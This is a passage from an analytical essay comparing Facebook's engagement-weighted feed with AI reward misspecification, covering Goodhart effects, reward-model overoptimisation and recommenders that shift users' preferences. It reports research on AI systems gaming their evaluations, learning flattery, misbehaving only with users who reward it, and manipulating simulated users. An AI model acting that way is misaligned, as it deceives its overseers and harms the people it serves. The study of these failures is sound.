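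| Extremal | The proxy tracks the target at ordinary values but not at extreme ones | Facebook's weight for live video, up to 600 times a like, spread several low-quality videos very fast |
| Causal | The proxy and the target go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target | Meta's assistant said "bye" more often because users tend to give a heart as they leave |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the proxy | European parties said they posted more attacks because attacks got engagement |

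Regressional failure is usually mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest isn't the best. Suppose post quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A post that scores 10 points above average can then be expected to be only 5 points better than average, but ranking by the score still helps. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that this is ordinary error and beside the point of Goodhart's law, which is about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems fair for the Twitter feed as a whole, where ranking helped users very little but didn't leave them with less of what they wanted.

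A proxy's error does more damage if it is occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, the problem stays weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result. Suppose scores are roughly accurate, except that one post in a thousand gets a random bonus of up to a million points. Choosing from more posts then makes the result worse, because the top post out of ten is usually good, while the top post out of 10,000 is almost certainly the one with the biggest bonus and is only average in quality.

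Facebook's scores looked somewhat like this, averaging a few hundred while a few posts scored a billion. But nobody has reported what those posts were worth to users, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

The causal kind may also explain the flaw in Facebook's public case for MSI. People who received more comments and messages reported less loneliness, but perhaps partly because they had good friends, which a feed doesn't give people by producing more comments.

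Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial form of Goodhart's law with the (possibly legendary) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the payment. Reach on Facebook gave political parties a similar incentive, though the evidence that they responded to it comes mostly from the parties themselves.

None of these mechanisms depends on whether people wrote the objective by hand or a model learned it, which is a good reason to accept that AI training shares some of the features that mattered in Facebook's case.

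### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail even if it perfectly measures everything it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a designer who cares about several things, all of which draw on a limited resource such as users' attention, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them.

In their example, the designer of a feed cares about ad revenue, meaningful interactions, variety of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only revenue and interactions in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. Total value is the sum of the four amounts. Attention is limited, which the example represents by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. The table follows one possible path, with starting values invented for illustration.

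| Stage | Revenue | Interactions | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Complete | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation raises total value, because revenue and interactions start low and increase a lot for a small loss of variety and well-being. Later the gains shrink relative to the losses. The last step adds about 0.1 to the proxy and lowers total value by nearly 2, but anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

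The general theorem is harsher than the example. It says that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any level one cares to name, if these conditions hold:

- People value more of everything on the list, and more of anything uses up the shared resource.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit is worth less and less compared with what it uses up.
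- The machine pushes the proxy as far as it will go, and nobody changes the proxy.
- At least one of the omitted values can fall far enough.

Facebook didn't meet these conditions well. Its staff changed the weights repeatedly, and users could leave if the feed got bad enough. The theorem also concerns forced trade-offs, where the proxy can rise only if something else falls. Facebook hadn't pushed engagement that far. It had weighted angry reactions badly, and when it stopped counting them, misinformation fell and activity stayed the same.

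So the theorem is a better guide to what a much stronger optimiser would do than to what happened in 2018. This limits the 2018 case's value as a precedent, but it also gives some support to the claim that stronger optimisation is more dangerous.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the values that the proxy omits as it found them, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always contains what they currently care about most. In their model, revision produces steady improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. OpenAI reacted to its sycophantic update within days, while Facebook took about three years to reduce the "angry" weight to zero.

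*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means to an end can lead to severe failure. For example, people have to open an app before they can have a worthwhile conversation on it, so a company may be tempted to reward time in the app too. Suppose a good conversation is worth 100 points, but the user then closes the app for 1,000 minutes, which averages about 0.1 points a minute. If the objective gives 1 point for each minute of scrolling, the best policy is to keep her scrolling and never let her reach the conversation. Engagement is a means in this sense, though a ranker that predicts only the next reaction would not learn this policy.

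### Optimising too hard against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of stronger optimisation on chat assistants, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

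The gold score rose at first, in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model. Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubled the improvement, and as the divergence grew further, the score stalled or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy. Their law is roughly:

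improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit that the data can support and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. This limit is severe because it grows only with the logarithm of M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the developer can allow twice the KL divergence, but the improvement rises by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues prove a version of this law for an idealised model. The law also fitted very well when they tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

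In both studies the judge was another model, so they show a proxy diverging from a better proxy, not from people's welfare. Han and colleagues' experiment with heart reactions is closer to real use. As the weight on hearts rose, each extra heart came with a larger loss of helpfulness. But helpfulness fell from the start, whereas Gao and colleagues saw an initial rise.

The feed research has no comparable curves. Facebook tested its 2018 score at three strengths before launch, but the published accounts don't report how users' welfare differed between them. We therefore don't know whether Facebook optimised MSI too hard or whether it was a poor guide at any strength.

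Gao and colleagues also warned that their law might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. Some AI systems can now game their evaluations, as a few of Chen and colleagues' research agents did.

### Weights in a file and objectives in a network

Facebook's staff could look up the weight of an angry reaction, which was 1.5 likes, and change it to zero. A learned preference for flattery has no single setting to edit, because it is spread across the parameters of a reward model and then those of the assistant trained with it. OpenAI therefore dealt with its sycophantic update by going back to an older model.

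Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the danger as machines pursuing fixed objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". This description fits Facebook's formula better than a chat assistant, whose developers inserted a procedure for learning an objective and found out afterwards what it had learned. That makes the AI problem harder to diagnose than Facebook's was, so in that respect the precedent probably understates the risk.

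Facebook could read its ranking weights, but this helped less than one might expect. An employee asked early on whether the reaction weights would favor controversial posts, and the company still took years to find out and act. Staff could see from the weights what the formula rewarded, but not which posts would earn the rewards. To learn that, they had to run tests and look at the feed. AI developers can run similar tests by comparing how a reward model scores a flattering answer and a candid one. The feed's predictions also came from neural networks that nobody could read, so the difference in readability between Facebook's system and a learned training objective is one of degree.

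Russell proposes that a machine should treat what people do as uncertain evidence of what they want, instead of treating a signal as the goal itself. A robot would then take a person's thanks as evidence that it had done well, but would gain nothing by extracting more thanks. Reward models partly follow this proposal, since they infer a preference from many judgements, but training then usually pushes the assistant towards the inferred score as if it were certain. The overoptimisation results show how this can make the assistant's answers worse when the score is based on limited data.

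### Who searches for the high scores

On Facebook, the ranker chose among about a thousand posts each time a user opened the app. Publishers and parties did the rest of the searching over months, by trying different posts, seeing which ones spread and writing more like them. In AI training, the model itself writes the answers, and the training process favours whatever scores best over thousands of steps. The set of possible answers is also far larger than any inventory of posts. That size matters in theory because, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that an agent optimising over a large enough space of outcomes will, with high probability, do catastrophically badly.

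A language model in training can find a flaw in its proxy objective faster than a political party could, and can find flaws that no person would think of. For example, Meta's assistant learned in training that goodbyes attract heart reactions, without any publisher trying to game the metric.

In other ways the feed is harder to control than a model in training. Polish parties already wanted votes before Facebook changed the feed, and Facebook could not retrain them. Vendrov and Nixon point out that large platforms are also under constant attack from intelligence agencies and from companies trying to raise their rankings. An AI developer controls the model that is searching for ways to earn reward, so it can stop the training, inspect the answers and penalise a bad habit it knows about. But Williams and colleagues found with simulated users that a model can learn to misbehave with only those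 users who reward it, where a developer is unlikely to look.

### A wrong measure or a company that wanted engagement

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect relative to the goal that "the optimizer intends". If Facebook intended to serve its users and chose a poor measure of that, it misspecified its objective. If it intended to increase engagement, the measure was accurate and the fault lay in the company's incentives. Only the first case would be a precedent for the problem Russell describes.

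There are good reasons to suspect incentives. In *Beyond Engagement*, an article for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Jonathan Stray points out that engagement serves a platform's business whether the money comes from ads, subscriptions or donations, because a platform with no engagement has no users. So changing the business model wouldn't remove the incentive.

The two explanations predict different behavior once a company learns of a harm. A company that has made a mistake should correct the formula, while one that wants the engagement should do so only if it loses little engagement. Facebook's record mostly fits the second explanation, since it removed the weight on "angry" reactions without reducing activity but refused a broader fix that might have lowered MSI. Fear of political attack explains some of its other refusals.

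Much of the concern about advanced AI is that developers won't notice a harmful objective or won't be able to correct it. Facebook's feed change is a weaker precedent for this risk because staff noticed the problem, and the company could have changed the weights at any time without interference from the ranker. The company knew something about the harms that remained after 2019 and chose to tolerate them.

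One can reply that an uncorrected machine is dangerous even if somebody could have corrected it. Revising the proxy works only if somebody is willing to do it, and Facebook judged proposed revisions by their effect on the proxy itself. AI companies could easily do the same with daily users or return visits. This part of the precedent applies to AI almost unchanged because it concerns companies' decisions rather than how their systems learn. Better reward models would do little about a company that knows its assistant flatters people and likes the effect on usage. Outside audits or a tax on engagement, as Germano and colleagues suggest, might do more.

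OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its GPT-4o update looks more like the correction of a mistake. But users had complained loudly and publicly, so withdrawing it served both the company's commercial interest and its users' welfare. How the company responds to milder flattery that users enjoy would be a better test of its motives.

### When a system pursues something other than its reward

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system pursues a goal that produced the rewarded behaviour during training but differs from the goal its developers meant to reward. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching the customer's door, and every customer's door in the training area happens to be red. The robot may learn to go to red doors. It would score perfectly in training, but if a later customer had a blue door, it would still navigate well and go to the wrong house.

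The reward in this example was correct, so a better measure of welfare wouldn't have helped. The robot needed more varied training, or a test that could distinguish the two goals before anyone relied on the robot.

The feed cases don't show goal misgeneralisation. Facebook's ranker calculated the sum that engineers had written and sorted posts by it. Its predictions could be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of post, but such errors wouldn't mean it had a different goal. Meta's assistant doesn't show it either, since messages that said goodbye did tend to get more hearts, and hearts were part of its reward. Social media therefore provides no evidence for or against the view that goal misgeneralisation is the main danger in advanced AI. Relying on the precedent also carries some risk, because it encourages people to think that a good enough objective would solve the problem.

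### Whether feeds make people more predictable

In a written statement to senators, Russell said that recommender systems gradually modify people's preferences and personalities "in order to turn them into more predictable consumers of content". If this is right, social media would be a much closer precedent for dangerous AI than if feeds only had side effects, because the systems would have learned a strategy that nobody gave them and used it on people.

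The claim is that feeds change what people want, that this makes them easier to predict, and that the system chooses posts because they have this effect. The last part depends on whether the system plans ahead.

Suppose a recommender has to choose which of two videos to show a user. She has a 10% chance of clicking on a cooking video, and seeing it wouldn't change her interests, so her chance of clicking on each of the next ten posts would also be 10%. She has only an 8% chance of clicking on a conspiracy video, but seeing it would draw her into the subject and raise her chance of clicking on each of the next ten posts to 15%.

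| | Cooking video | Conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click now | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Expected clicks on the next ten posts | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.58 |

Suppose a user is more likely to click on a cooking video than a conspiracy video, but watching the conspiracy video would make her click more later. A system that predicts only her next action would show her the cooking video, while a system that plans for total clicks would show her the conspiracy video because of how it would change her.

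The engagement formulas of Facebook and X, as the companies have described them, add up predictions about how people will respond to a particular post. Downstream MSI extended the predictions to other people's later comments and shares, but not to changes in the user. Such a ranker can still change people by accident. If it shows someone hostile posts because they get comments, she may grow more hostile. But hostile posts would rank highly even if they never changed anybody, so their high ranking is not evidence that the ranker has a strategy for changing users.

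Some systems do plan, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) write that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use it. To see what such a system might learn, they simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that chose 30 articles for each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources.

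With the left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It then got more clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It exploited every user in this way except the centrist.

Showing a user articles she is unlikely to click on can increase her total clicks if it makes her more likely to click on later ones. A moderate left-wing user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, so 30 such articles would bring 9 clicks on average. Suppose she saw 15 right-wing articles first, with a 10% chance of clicking on each, and they raised her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the simulation's maximum of 75%. She would then click on an average of 1.5 of the right-wing articles and 11.25 of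 the next 15 left-wing ones, for a total of 12.75 clicks.

But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, based on research in which seeing the other side's views hardened people's own. Levy's field experiment on Facebook suggests the opposite, since people offered news from the opposing side were slightly less hostile afterwards than people offered news from their own. The simulation shows that a planning system will use such an effect if it exists, but not that it exists in real users.

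In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared recommenders that plan ahead with ones that consider only the next step. They tested both on simulated users whose tastes shifted towards whatever they expected to see. They scored the users' choices against three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

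| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, but its choices had no value by users' original tastes. The next-step system also shifted users' tastes, though less. With the penalty, a planning system served users' original tastes far better than the next-step system and got only about 8% less engagement. So planning was harmful because of the objective the system was given.

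Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and acknowledge that real settings may differ. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences there is in practice.

A system that doesn't plan might still come to manipulate people if its developers' selection process favors manipulation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a program two random numbers to predict. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in later rounds. With ordinary training, the program didn't learn to use this effect. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs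 learned to guess above 0.5, which made their current predictions worse but later ones better, although the scoring rule hadn't changed. In a simulated news feed, this kind of selection also made users' interests shift sooner and further.

Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a ranker for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. A version that happened to make users more predictable could be chosen, even if it only predicted the next click. But a company compares far fewer versions than Krueger and colleagues' procedure did, and the gain from changing users would have to be large enough to detect among everything else that affects engagement. The worry is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence for it.

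Field evidence covers only parts of Russell's claim. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed changed some users' political opinions and which accounts they followed. The study didn't test whether those users became easier to predict, and a ranker that predicts only the next action could have had the same effect. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for those phenomena as mixed and notes that almost every paper defines them differently.

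The closest experiment is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised trial of a platform's campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the change, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. To support Russell's claim, the recommender would have had to start the change itself, but the platform's staff started it.

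A platform could test the claim directly by giving some users a ranked feed and others a random selection of posts for a year. It could then show both groups the same new posts and compare how well a single model predicts each group's clicks. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Even a positive result would show only that feeds make people more predictable. To show that a feed does this because it increases later clicks, researchers would also need to find that it selects posts that get less engagement now, as the simulated recommenders did.
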